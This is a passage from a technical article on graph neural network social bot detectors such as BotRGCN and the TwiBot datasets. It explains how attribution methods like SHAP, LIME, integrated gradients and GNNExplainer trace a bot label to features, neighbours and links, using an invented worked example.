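# Explaining the decisions of graph-based social bot detectors

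## How a graph-based detector decides that an account is a bot

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. A bot detector scores how likely each account is to be a bot, then labels it "bot" or "human". A graph-based detector computes the score from the account's own profile and posts and from the accounts it is linked to, mostly through follows. Most current graph-based detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute an output for each node of a network from that node's features and those of the nodes around it. Because the computation combines many numbers from many accounts, neither a moderator nor the account's owner can tell from the detector why the account got its label. Explanation methods try to find the reason by tracing the label to particular features, neighbours and links.

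### What counts as a social bot

Researchers disagree about what counts as a social bot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines social bots as algorithms that automatically produce content and interact with humans while trying to imitate and perhaps change their behaviour. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) makes imitation the deciding criterion, so it classes an account that only posts messages as a spam bot, but a helpful account that converses like a person as a social bot. *Exploring social bots* (2024) compares definitions from the literature and finds that they range from "any account under software control" to versions that require an intention to mimic people.

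In practice, the training dataset determines what a detector counts as a bot. In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) focused on bots with malicious goals and asked annotators to look for five signs: unoriginal tweets, highly automated activity, links to phishing or advertising, identical repeated tweets and irrelevant web addresses. A detector trained on such data learns to find accounts like the ones those annotators called bots, so its "bot" label means only that an account resembles them.

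### Why detectors use links

The simplest detectors classify each account from its own record, and some features in that record separate bots from humans well. In the corpus used in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), bot accounts were on average about two years newer than human accounts, a gap of 1.55 standard deviations. They also had fewer followers, almost never had a verified badge, and more often kept the default profile.

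However, bot operators control much of this record. Feng, Tan and colleagues, in *TwiBot-22* (2022), describe bots that tamper with the features detectors rely on and that hide a few malicious tweets among tweets stolen from real users. Language models have since made convincing text easy to produce. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, replaced the text of selected bots with matched human text. The part of their detector that used only text then performed much worse, while the part that used the graph performed about as well as before. They did not change the bots' links, so the test tells us little about how well the detector handles disguised links.

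The usual argument for using links, made in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), is that an operator can write any profile but has little control over the account's position in the network, because the other side must accept a friend request before a connection exists. This fits friendship networks better than Twitter (now X), where one account can normally follow another without asking. A Twitter bot chooses freely whom it follows but has much less control over who follows it. Detectors use links in both directions, although followers are harder to fake.

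*TwiBot-22* also re-implemented 35 detectors and measured how much the graph contributes. The five most accurate detectors on each of its two main datasets all used the graph. Removing the graph component from BotRGCN, a detector described below, lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 82.6% on TwiBot-20 and from 79.7% to 75.4% on TwiBot-22. On the second dataset its F1 score, which balances the share of bots caught against the share of bot labels that are right, fell much further, from 57.5 to 41.2. Links improve detection, but much of the performance still comes from an account's own features, so an explanation limited to either kind of evidence can easily leave out much of the basis for a decision.

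### From accounts to a score

*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) is simple enough to trace from input to label, and later papers still use it as a baseline. It treats every Twitter account as a node and represents follows as two types of link, "following" and "follower", because following someone and being followed carry different information.

The detector first represents each account as a feature vector with four parts. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa, converts the profile description into a vector, which forms the first part. It also converts each tweet into a vector, and the detector averages these to form the second. The third part contains six counts (followers, followings, likes, tweets, days active and the length of the screen name). The fourth contains eleven yes-or-no features, such as whether the account has a verified badge and whether it still has the default profile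 image. The detector passes each part through a small learned layer and joins the results.

Then comes message passing, the step that makes the detector a graph neural network. In each round, every account updates its vector with the vectors of its neighbours, that is, of the accounts joined to it by a link in either direction. One round of BotRGCN computes

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \Theta_{\text{self}}\,x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \Theta_r\,x_j^{(l)}$$

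Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of account $i$ after $l$ rounds, $R$ is the set of link types, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours that account $i$ has through links of type $r$. The matrices $\Theta_{\text{self}}$ and $\Theta_r$ hold weights learned in training. In each round, the detector averages the neighbours' vectors separately for each link type, weights each average with that type's matrix, and adds the results to the account's own weighted vector. The scheme comes from *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), which introduced separate weights for each type and direction of link and a self-connection that lets a node keep its own information.

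The formula shows much of why these detectors are hard to explain. Because it divides by $|N_r(i)|$, a neighbour's influence depends on how many others there are. A follower supplies half of the follower average if there are two followers, and a thousandth if there are a thousand. The same neighbour also has a different effect as a follower than as an account followed, since the two link types have different matrices. After a second round, the vector also contains information from neighbours' neighbours, which may have no direct link to the labelled account. BotRGCN uses two rounds, which gave its designers better results than other depths relative to the training required.

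Newer detectors keep the same basic structure but change how much the neighbours count. For example, *Neighborhood perceivable graph neural network for relational heterogeneous Twitter bot detection* (Li, Lu and Chen, 2026) multiplies each link type's average by a gate, a number that the detector sets separately for each account. The gate depends on how mixed the account's neighbourhood looks and how well the neighbourhood agrees with the account.

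After the last round, a final layer turns the account's vector into a probability of "bot" and a probability of "human" that sum to 1. The detector labels the account a bot if the bot probability is above a threshold. Many detectors use 0.5, including *RABot* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but Qian and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on held-out data. Across five ways of combining the parts of their detector on TwiBot-22, the best threshold ranged from 0.18 to 0.70, while F1 varied by less than 0.01. The large shift in the threshold came from calibration, which rescales scores to bring them closer to the actual frequency of bots. An account with a bot score of 0.4 would be labeled a bot at a threshold of 0.18 and a human at 0.70.

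Choosing a cutoff score for bots was a problem before GNNs. Botometer, a widely used tool that is not a neural network, rates accounts from 1 to 5, and *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) notes that published studies have used cutoffs ranging from 2.5 to 4.

### The TwiBot graphs

The two datasets in these comparisons come from overlapping teams led by Shangbin Feng. For TwiBot-20, Feng and colleagues began with 40 seed accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sports. Between July and September 2020, they collected accounts up to three steps from each seed, tracing follows in both directions. The dataset contains 229,573 accounts, with 38 profile fields and up to 200 recent tweets for each. Only 11,826 accounts are labelled, 6,589 of them as bots. The features of the unlabelled accounts still affect the scores of their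 labelled neighbours.

The resulting graph is sparse. Feng and colleagues report 227,979 links in the version they built for BotRGCN, or about one per account. (The dataset paper gives 455,958 follow relationships, exactly twice as many, probably because it counts each follow from both ends.) A neighbourhood in TwiBot-20 is therefore a fragment of the account's real one, and an explanation can include only neighbours that the crawl kept.

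TwiBot-22 started in January 2022 from a single account, @NeurIPSConf, which belongs to a machine learning conference. Feng and colleagues again expanded along follows, but this time they favoured neighbours that differed in things like follower count, to include a wider range of accounts. The dataset has one million accounts, of which 139,943, or 14%, are bots. Tweets, lists and hashtags are also nodes, and there are 14 types of link, including posting, liking, mentioning and retweeting. The graph has about 93 million nodes and 170 million links, but only 3.7 million of the links are follows between accounts. Crowd workers supplied most of the labels for TwiBot-20, and programs trained on 1,000 expert judgements supplied those for TwiBot-22; both methods left faults that explanations can help to find.

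### Homophily, heterophily and bots that follow humans

Averaging over neighbours works best when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked accounts to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite. The simplest measure of homophily is the fraction of links that join accounts with the same label.

Early graph-based detectors assumed high homophily, meaning that real accounts link to each other and turn away most fake accounts, which end up clustered together. This assumption has not held up well. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a large study of Renren, a Chinese social network, which found fake accounts embedded in real communities. *Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Network for Social Bot Detection* (Jiebin, Xian and colleagues, 2025) describes social graphs in which most links are between humans or between a human and a bot, and few are between bots.

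Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BotSCL*, measured homophily on both TwiBot datasets, separately for each class and link type, using only links with a label at both ends. For bots, their ratio is the share of links that lead to other bots; for humans it is the share that lead to other humans. Subtracting the human ratio from 100% puts both classes on the same footing:

| Dataset | Link type | Links from humans that lead to bots | Links from bots that lead to bots |
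|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | follower | 18.6% | 29.0% |
| TwiBot-20 | following | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| TwiBot-22 | follower | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| TwiBot-22 | following | 3.8% | 6.3% |

The levels vary widely between rows, partly because bots are a majority of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 and a small minority in TwiBot-22. For a detector that averages over neighbours, the gap between the last two columns matters more than the levels, and it is small, at about 2 to 10 percentage points. Bots have more bots around them than humans do, but judged by labels alone, their neighbourhoods look much alike.

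When bots follow humans, their vectors become even more similar to human ones, because each link adds a human's vector to the bot's average. Bots can likewise make a human's vector more bot-like. Li and colleagues describe a human user whom many bots attack during a surge of online opinion. The bots' features dilute the user's own, and the detector becomes less accurate on that user. Heterophily does not necessarily prevent detection, since a detector could learn that human-like neighbours are a sign of a bot. But that pattern does not help where humans also have mostly human neighbours, as in TwiBot-22.

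Two experiments show how links between bots and humans affect accuracy. *HOFA* (2023) sorted the bots in another Twitter dataset, MGTAB-22, by the share of their neighbours with the same label, and a basic GNN did worse on the bots with low shares. Wu and colleagues removed the links between bots and humans a tenth at a time and saw the accuracy of four detectors, including BotRGCN, rise steadily until all four performed about equally. But choosing which links to remove requires the true labels, and the remaining links reveal those labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that links between bots and humans reduce accuracy than of how much a working detector could gain by dropping some of them. Several newer detectors try to weigh such links differently, and some also output reasons for their labels.

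### Account A

An invented account, A, makes the arithmetic concrete. A has been adding follows quickly, which gives it a follow-growth value of f = 1, and it has no verified badge, so v = 0. Accounts B and C follow A, and A follows D and E. From each neighbour's own features the detector has computed a signal s, positive for bot-like and negative for human-like: 2 for B, 2 for C, 0 for D and −1 for E. The detector's score for A is

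$$z = -0.5 + 0.5f - 2v + 2 \times \text{mean}(s)$$

The four signals average 0.75, so z = −0.5 + 0.5 − 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns this into a bot probability of 0.82. The detector labels the account a bot because this probability is above the threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0.

This is a much simplified version of BotRGCN. It has one round of message passing, represents each neighbour by a single number instead of a long vector, uses no text, and takes one average over followers and followed accounts together. It keeps the basic structure of the computation, in which the account's own features and a summary of its neighbours add up to a score.

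### Three questions about one label

Someone who asks why A is labelled a bot could want to know any of three things. One is why the detector output "bot". The formula and its inputs answer that completely for A, but a real detector has thousands of weights, so the answer is harder to find, and explanation methods are meant to find it.

The detector's calculation cannot establish whether an account really is a bot, because the detector goes through the same steps whether it is right or wrong. When Wu and colleagues ran BotRGCN on TwiBot-22, about a quarter of the accounts it flagged were labelled human, and it missed more than half of the bots. The decisions to flag those human accounts can be explained as completely as the correct ones. To find out what an account is, somebody has to look at evidence from outside the detector, such as who runs the account and how it posts.

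A detector's weights cannot confirm why bots behave as they do. Wu and colleagues suggest that bots interact with humans to gain influence and escape detection, which is a claim about the operators' motives. A weight only records a regularity in the training data, whatever produced it. The weight of −2 on the verified badge might reflect how bots operate, or it might reflect the labelling, because the TwiBot-20 team counted every verified account as human.

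An explanation of the detector answers only the first question. It can refer to A's features, neighbours or links. Features are A's own properties, here f and v. Neighbours are B, C, D and E, along with whatever made their signals high or low. Links are the connections themselves, such as B following A. Changing a neighbour's signal affects the mean differently from removing its link, though the two are easy to confuse. If B's signal dropped to 0, A would still have four neighbours, with a mean signal of 0.25. If B unfollowed A, A would have three neighbours, with a mean of 0.33.

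## Tracing a bot label to profile and activity features

An attribution is a number showing how far one feature, neighbour or link pushed an account's bot score up or down. People can follow a decision tree or a linear model directly, but deep neural networks need an added technique, according to *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023). Account A's score z is linear, so anyone can read its weights. But the four most common attribution methods give different answers on whether A's missing badge is a reason for its label.

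### Four ways to divide a score

The cheapest method, gradient times input, starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the score F changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It multiplies that rate by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

For A, follow growth contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the badge contributes −2 × 0 = 0. Each neighbour's signal makes up a quarter of the mean, so its gradient is 2 × ¼ = 0.5. B and C therefore contribute 1 each, D contributes 0 and E contributes −0.5. The contributions add up to 2.0, the difference between A's score of 1.5 and the −0.5 that the formula gives when every input is zero. In effect, the method treats a feature as absent when its value is zero.

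The total matches that gap only because z is linear. The bot probability is not, since it flattens out as it approaches 1. Applied to the probability, gradient times input gives contributions that sum to 0.30, although the probability rises by 0.44 between the all-zero case (0.38) and A (0.82). Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline x′ to the account x:

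$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). With a baseline of zero, follow growth contributes 0.11 to A's probability, B and C contribute 0.22 each, and E contributes −0.11, for a total of 0.44. A feature counts as absent when it has its baseline value, which someone has to choose.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to find which properties help a community of nodes stay hidden from a GNN. The score of an account with M features equals the average score φ₀ plus one contribution per feature:

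$$F(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[\bar F(S \cup \{i\}) - \bar F(S)\big]$$

Here S is any set of features that leaves out feature i, and F̄(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the account's own values and the rest take values from other accounts. The bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the set, and the fraction weights that change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could join. The order matters when features interact. Suppose a detector adds 2 points only to accounts that both follow others quickly and have no badge. When an account with both traits is compared with an account that has neither, the trait that joins last gets both points, so averaging over the two orders gives each trait 1 point.

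Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) describes how one estimator, KernelSHAP, builds its samples. It keeps the account's values for some features and treats the others as absent by replacing their values with those of a randomly chosen record.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the detector with a simple model that imitates it near one account. It generates many variants of the account, scores each with the detector, and fits a linear model in which similar variants count for more:

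$$\min_{w}\;\sum_k \pi(x_k)\Big(F(x_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_{ki}\Big)^2 + \Omega(w), \qquad \pi(x_k) = e^{-d(x,\,x_k)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In the usual version for tabular data, $m_{ki}$ is 1 if variant k still matches the account on feature i and 0 otherwise. For a number such as follower count, matching means falling in the same range. The distance d measures how far a variant is from the account, the kernel width σ sets how quickly a variant's influence falls with distance, and the penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. The fitted weights $w_i$ are the explanation. KernelSHAP fits a similar linear model, but it weights each variant by the number of features that kept their values rather than by distance.

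### The missing badge

Suppose that 40% of the accounts in the comparison population are verified. The four methods then give the missing badge these contributions to A's score z:

| Method | What A's badge value is compared with | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | no badge (v = 0) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | no badge (v = 0) | 0 |
| SHAP | the badge value of a random account in the population | −2 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.8 |
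| LIME, if the linear fit is exact | a badge (v = 1) | +2 |

All four numbers are correct. They differ because each method compares A with something different. A reader who sees only "badge: 0" or "badge: +2" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

The choice of baseline can also change which of A's own features looks most important. With a zero baseline, follow growth contributes 0.5 and the missing badge contributes nothing, so A appears to be flagged for following too fast. If average follow growth in the population is 0.2, the SHAP value for follow growth is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the missing badge, at 0.8, becomes the main reason.

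The SHAP value also depends on which accounts are in the population. If a share p of them is verified, A's missing badge contributes 2p. That contribution would be almost zero if the population contained only accounts that the detector has already flagged, since few of them are likely to have badges, and the full 2 if it contained only verified journalists.

A zero baseline hides the effect of lacking something, including several common signs of a bot, such as having no badge or no likes. In a real detector, zero may also mean different things for different features. Designers often rescale counts by subtracting the average, so a rescaled follower count of zero means an average number of followers, while zero for a yes-or-no feature still means "no". Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0.4 for the badge would agree with SHAP here, but an account either has a badge or doesn't, so a nonlinear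 detector's score at that baseline doesn't correspond to any possible account.

### SHAP on detectors without a graph

Researchers first applied SHAP to bot detectors that combined many decision trees and relied entirely or mostly on each account's own record. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) designed a detector to be fast enough for the whole public stream of tweets. They limited it to 20 features from the user profile that Twitter attached to every tweet. Eight came directly from the profile, such as the follower count and the verified badge. They calculated the other twelve, including growth rates, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and how closely the screen name resembles a random string.

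Researchers trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on each of 247 combinations of eight labelled datasets. They chose a model trained on five of the datasets because it did consistently well in six tests.

SHAP showed that long screen names, following many accounts and adding follows quickly pushed this forest's score towards "bot". A verified badge, many followers, many likes and a high ratio of followers to accounts followed pushed it towards "human". Yang and colleagues took this as support for the idea that bots follow many accounts but attract few followers. They also warned that features interact. For example, a low number of likes usually raised the score, but it mattered less for accounts that were gaining followers quickly.

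Their other, more serious warning is that the picture depends on the training data. The forest had an AUC of 0.99 on two datasets that it had not seen in training, but only 0.68 and 0.60 on two others. (The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bot above a random human, so guessing gives 0.5.) SHAP explains the scores on the second pair of datasets as neatly as those on the first. When Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, which suggests that the same profile can point to a bot in one dataset and to a human in another.

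Leaving out a feature does not necessarily remove its influence. Yang and colleagues excluded account age because it reflected when researchers collected the data and because including it made the detector less accurate. But they calculated growth rates by dividing counts by account age, so some of the importance SHAP assigns to a fast growth rate may be due to a recent creation date.

Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework*, applied SHAP to a detector for the 2020 US election. They collected 15.6 million tweets with election hashtags, posted by 3.2 million users between 1 September and 3 November 2020. They labelled accounts using two existing tools, Botometer and BotSentinel, and kept only those that both scored very high or very low. They also counted as bots 2,389 accounts that Twitter had suspended,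 for a total of 4,569 bots and 7,267 normal users.

The detector uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It was trained on 228 features, selected from 335 covering profiles, tweet content, timing and retweets. Its F1 score was 0.916 on held-out accounts from September and 0.896 on data from October and early November.

The number of Twitter lists that included the account had the largest average SHAP value, and bots tended to appear on none. Bots also gave fewer likes for the age of their accounts and followed new accounts faster. Yang and colleagues found the same two patterns, which is some evidence that they extend beyond one dataset.

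However, the labels limit what can be concluded from this agreement. Botometer scores accounts partly on profile features, so the election detector may have learned some of Botometer's rules, which SHAP would then show as signs of a bot. Detection also transferred poorly between datasets despite the agreement. When Shevtsov and colleagues trained XGBoost on older public datasets, using only profile features, its AUC on the election accounts was about 0.61.

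They suggest that bots give few likes because liking is harder to program, and that bots follow quickly to gain visibility, but SHAP cannot confirm either explanation.

Some of the features that SHAP ranked are hard to interpret. One feature in the SHAP plot is the seventh number in the word vector for the hashtag that the account retweets most, and no moderator could explain to a user what a high value of it means. The problem is worse in detectors such as BotRGCN, where most of the input consists of text vectors. Adding up the contributions of all the numbers in one vector at least shows how much the account's tweets or profile description mattered, though not which words.

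### Bot-Detective

*Bot-Detective* (Kouvela, Dimitriadis and Vakali, 2020) presented a public website that scored Twitter accounts and gave reasons for the score. According to Datalab's project page, *Bot Detective*, the service used a random forest, showed an explanation for every feature that contributed to the score, and let visitors give feedback. Its makers believed it was the first explainable bot-detection service for Twitter.

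In *Social Botomics*, Dimitriadis, Georgiou and Vakali (2021) used LIME on an updated version of the detector to list the ten features with the most weight in each prediction. They had to choose the kernel width by hand, so they tested several and found that LIME's simple model differed more from the detector as the width increased. But a model with a very small width describes little beyond the account itself, so they chose a width of 5 as a compromise. LIME also generates its variants of the account at random, so its explanations can change between runs even with the width fixed.

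The update added a chart that marks the account's value for a feature on a histogram of values for the bots and humans in the training data. The chart is easier to understand than a list of weights, but it only shows how unusual the account's value is, and an unusual value may have had little effect on the score.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each of several kinds of bot, including spam bots, political bots and self-declared bots. No feature ranked in the top 25 for every kind. A feature ranking for bots in general therefore depends heavily on the mix of bots in the data, and the reasons that apply to most flagged accounts may not apply to a particular account.

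### What changes in a graph

In a graph-based detector, an account's score also depends on the features of other accounts. Suppose that B's signal of 2 consists of 1.5 for repeated tweets and 0.5 for being a new account. Because A's score has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to B's signal, B's repeated tweets add 0.75 to A's score, more than the 0.5 from A's own follow growth. An explanation that covers only A's profile would omit this reason, which A's owner can neither see nor change. One way to summarise such effects is to treat neighbours instead of features as the players and give each neighbour a single Shapley value.

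With two rounds of message passing, A's features also affect its score indirectly. B follows A, so B's vector after the first round contains some of A's features, and the second round passes that vector back to A. A gradient through the whole detector includes both the direct and indirect effects, but a method that changes A's profile and reuses its neighbours' stored vectors misses the indirect one.

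Correlated features also cause a problem, because a detector can divide its weight among them in many ways without changing its scores. Suppose a second feature, g, always equals follow growth f. Detectors that use 0.5f, 0.5g or 0.25f + 0.25g would give every account the same score, but gradient times input would produce three different explanations. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that such redundancy is common in bot data. They cut one set of 420 features to 145 and another of 309 to 100, and performance hardly changed.

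Some versions of SHAP reflect the correlation by splitting the credit between f and g, even if the detector uses only f. Other versions swap features independently, which can produce accounts that do not exist, such as one with a celebrity's badge and a newcomer's follower count. The detector was not trained on such accounts, but its scores for them still enter the average.

In a graph, the same overlap can exist between an account and its neighbours. Where bots tend to be followed by other bots, an account's profile and the average profile of its followers carry some of the same information. Two equally accurate detectors could rely on them in different proportions, so an explanation of one detector's label might point mainly to the account's profile and an explanation of the other's mainly to its followers. This difference matters a great deal to the account's owner, but it may come only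 from chance variation in training.

Finally, a "feature" of an account may be a summary of its neighbours. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system, in use for more than two years by then, that is built almost entirely on such summaries. The system, which is not a GNN, calculates more than 20,000 features for each account from linked users, groups, posts, photos, devices and internet addresses, usually up to two steps away. One such feature is the average age of an account's friends. The system summarises numbers by their minimum, maximum, mean, variance and two percentiles, and categories such as home country by measures such as the share of the most common value and the number of distinct values.

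Xu and colleagues left out the account's direct features, such as its own age. In an experimental spam detector, whether a user had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the detector flagged almost everyone who posted links. Attackers could also easily change direct features once they knew which ones mattered. A further reason for leaving out age, gender and country was to avoid penalising honest users who resemble the typical fake profile.

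As a result, an attribution for this system could never list the account's own age as a reason, but it could list the 75th percentile of its friends' account ages. Tracing that number back to particular accounts takes a second step, and how well it works depends on the summary statistic, because a maximum comes from one neighbour, or a few tied ones, while every neighbour contributes to a mean. The system also uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature and draws a new random sample each time it classifies the account, so the feature values and the reasons can change even when the account and its neighbours have not.

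A neural network then compresses the 20,000 features into 32 numbers, from which a small set of decision trees computes the final score. SHAP could easily explain the trees, but only in terms of those 32 numbers, none of which has a name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system's decisions hard to debug and understand. Facebook nevertheless estimated that the system had reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27%.

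### Separate explanations for each type of link

A feature may matter among the accounts that follow a user and not among those the user follows. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiSE*, developed a method that explains features separately for each type of relation in a graph. HiSE first splits the graph into one subgraph per relation. In each subgraph it takes the nodes within a few steps of the node to be explained and fits a linear model to the network's predictions for them:

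$$\min_{s_k}\;\sum_{i \in N_k} \mu_i\,(\hat y_i - s_k^\top X_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert s_k \rVert_1$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of nearby nodes under relation k, $X_i$ holds the features of node i, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network assigns to one class for that node. The weight $\mu_i$ is larger for nodes with stronger connections to the target. The last term, scaled by λ, pushes most weights in $s_k$ to exactly zero, so only a few features remain. HiSE repeats the fit for each class and averages the results.

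HiSE combines the relations by weighting each one according to how closely the network's predictions on that relation's subgraph alone match its predictions on the full graph.

HiSE resembles LIME, but it uses real nodes instead of invented variants, so it doesn't have to define what an absent feature is. However, its linear model describes how predictions differ between nearby nodes, which may not match what would happen if one node's feature changed. If most of A's bot-like neighbours happened to have long screen names, HiSE could give screen-name length a large weight even if the detector ignored it.

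Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether HiSE finds the features that a network relies on. They added 30% random noise features to the data and trained networks on it to at least 85% accuracy. They then used HiSE to pick the 10 or 20 most important features for each of 200 test nodes. For each node, they trained ten new networks on only those features and counted how often these gave the node the same label as the original network. They ran the test in 16 settings, combining four types of network, two datasets and the two numbers of features.

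HiSE had the highest agreement in 13 of the 16 comparisons, ahead of seven alternatives, with scores from 0.64 to 0.95. Randomly chosen features scored surprisingly well, between 0.47 and 0.89, and HiSE beat them by about 0.13 on average. It also picked noise features less often than the other methods in most settings. It was the fastest of the six dedicated explanation methods timed, taking 0.1 to 3.8 seconds per node.

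The test measures whether the chosen features contain enough information to reproduce the label. High agreement does not prove that HiSE found the features the original network used, because a new network could reach the same label through correlated features instead.

Both datasets consist of academic papers linked through shared authors and similar relations, and Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test HiSE on social media accounts. The method would suit BotRGCN's "follower" and "following" links, but it averages feature weights over classes, and that step would have to change. A bot detector's two probabilities sum to 1, so a feature that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the signed weights would average to zero. A version for bots would have to keep only the weights for the "bot" class.

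## Tracing a bot label to neighbours and links

Gradient times input assigned a contribution of 1 to each of A's neighbours, B and C. We cannot tell from these values what the score would have been if B had never followed A, or which few links are enough to produce the label.

Four methods developed for graph neural networks in general can help trace a bot label to neighbours and links. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX each return an explanatory subgraph, a small set of neighbours and links offered as the reason for the label. CF-GNNExplainer returns a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would change the label. All four are post-hoc explainers, separate methods applied to a trained detector.

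### Two ways to take a neighbour away

All four methods judge a neighbour or link by running the detector with less of it, or without it. There are two ways to do this. Deletion removes the link, so the detector averages over the neighbours that remain. Zeroing keeps the link but replaces the neighbour's signal with 0. For A, whose bot probability is 0.82, the results differ:

| Neighbour taken away | Bot probability after deletion | Bot probability after zeroing |
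|---|---|---|
| B | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| E | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The results differ because only deletion changes the number of neighbours in A's average. This matters more for D, whose signal is already 0. Zeroing D changes nothing, but deleting it raises the bot probability because its neutral signal had been lowering the average. D therefore counts as a reason for "human" only under deletion.

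Deleting B's link simulates B unfollowing A, while zeroing B simulates B still following A but looking neutral. Either can be the right comparison, but an explanation is ambiguous unless it specifies which one was used.

The choice is usually built into the method or the software. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) recomputes each node's number of links after every deletion. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced SubgraphX, sets the features of absent nodes to zero. For GNNExplainer, the choice depends on the implementation. The library described in *PyG 2.0* (2025) multiplies each message by a weight between 0 and 1, so in a detector that averages messages, a link with weight 0 still counts as one of the four.

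Yuan and colleagues prefer zeroing because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. This is a good reason for molecules, where removing an atom can leave an impossible molecule. It is a weaker reason for follow graphs, since a graph with one fewer follow could easily have occurred. A zeroed account is a less realistic input, because probably no real tweet would produce a text vector of zeros.

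### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the first general method for explaining any GNN's prediction. It starts with every account and link that can affect the score, which for BotRGCN means everything within two steps. Within that neighbourhood it looks for the subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the detector's output Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

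H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the label. H(Y) is constant for a trained detector, so the method searches for the subgraph that gives the lowest uncertainty when it is the detector's only input.

Two problems prevent anyone from using this objective directly. A neighbourhood with M links has $2^M$ subgraphs, far too many to test. Entropy is also low whenever the detector is sure of something, so a subgraph that made it certain A was human would score well too. Ying and colleagues solve the first problem with a soft mask, which gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. They solve the second by maximising the probability of one chosen label, usually the one the detector gave. With the two penalties that they add written out, the objective is

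$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X_c\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk}) + \lambda_2 \sum_{j,k} h\big(\sigma(M_{jk})\big)$$

Here $A_c$ lists the links in the neighbourhood, $X_c$ holds the accounts' features, and σ turns each entry of M into a weight between 0 and 1. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises the total weight. In the last term, $h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$ is highest at a weight of 0.5, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1. The method adjusts M by gradient descent, then discards links with low weights. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) notes that most implementations include penalties of this kind.

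When masks scale the messages, A's score is $z = m_B + m_C - 0.5\,m_E$, where each m is a link's weight. D does not appear because its signal is 0. The probability of "bot" is highest when B and C have weight 1 and E has weight 0. The size penalty removes D, which would otherwise keep whatever weight it started with. GNNExplainer therefore returns B and C. The detector's bot probability for A is 0.88 on that subgraph, compared with 0.82 when all links are kept.

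The result depends on $\lambda_1$, which someone has to choose. Below about 0.12, both links keep their full weight. At 0.2, the best total weight for B and C is only 1.39, and the size penalty is the same however that total is split between them. The entropy penalty then favours giving one of them most of the weight. If the method discards links with weights below 0.5, the explanation may contain only B or only C, and which one can vary between runs with the random starting mask. Because B and C are interchangeable to the detector, an explanation that names only one misleadingly suggests that it matters more than the other.

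GNNExplainer also learns a mask over features. To test a feature, it replaces the value with one drawn from other nodes, much as SHAP does, so "missing" means something different for a feature than for a link. In the original design, all accounts in the subgraph share the same feature mask. The explanation can therefore keep "repeated tweets" for A and all its neighbours, but cannot single out B's repeated tweets.

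### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to start from scratch for every account. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small neural network, PGExplainer, that scores the links of any account. To explain account v, it gives the link between accounts j and k a score

$$\omega_{jk} = \text{MLP}\big([h_j;\, h_k;\, h_v]\big)$$

where the h are the vectors that the detector has computed for the three accounts, and MLP is the small network. Including $h_v$ allows the same link to matter for one account and not for another. During training, the method draws a random weight for each link:

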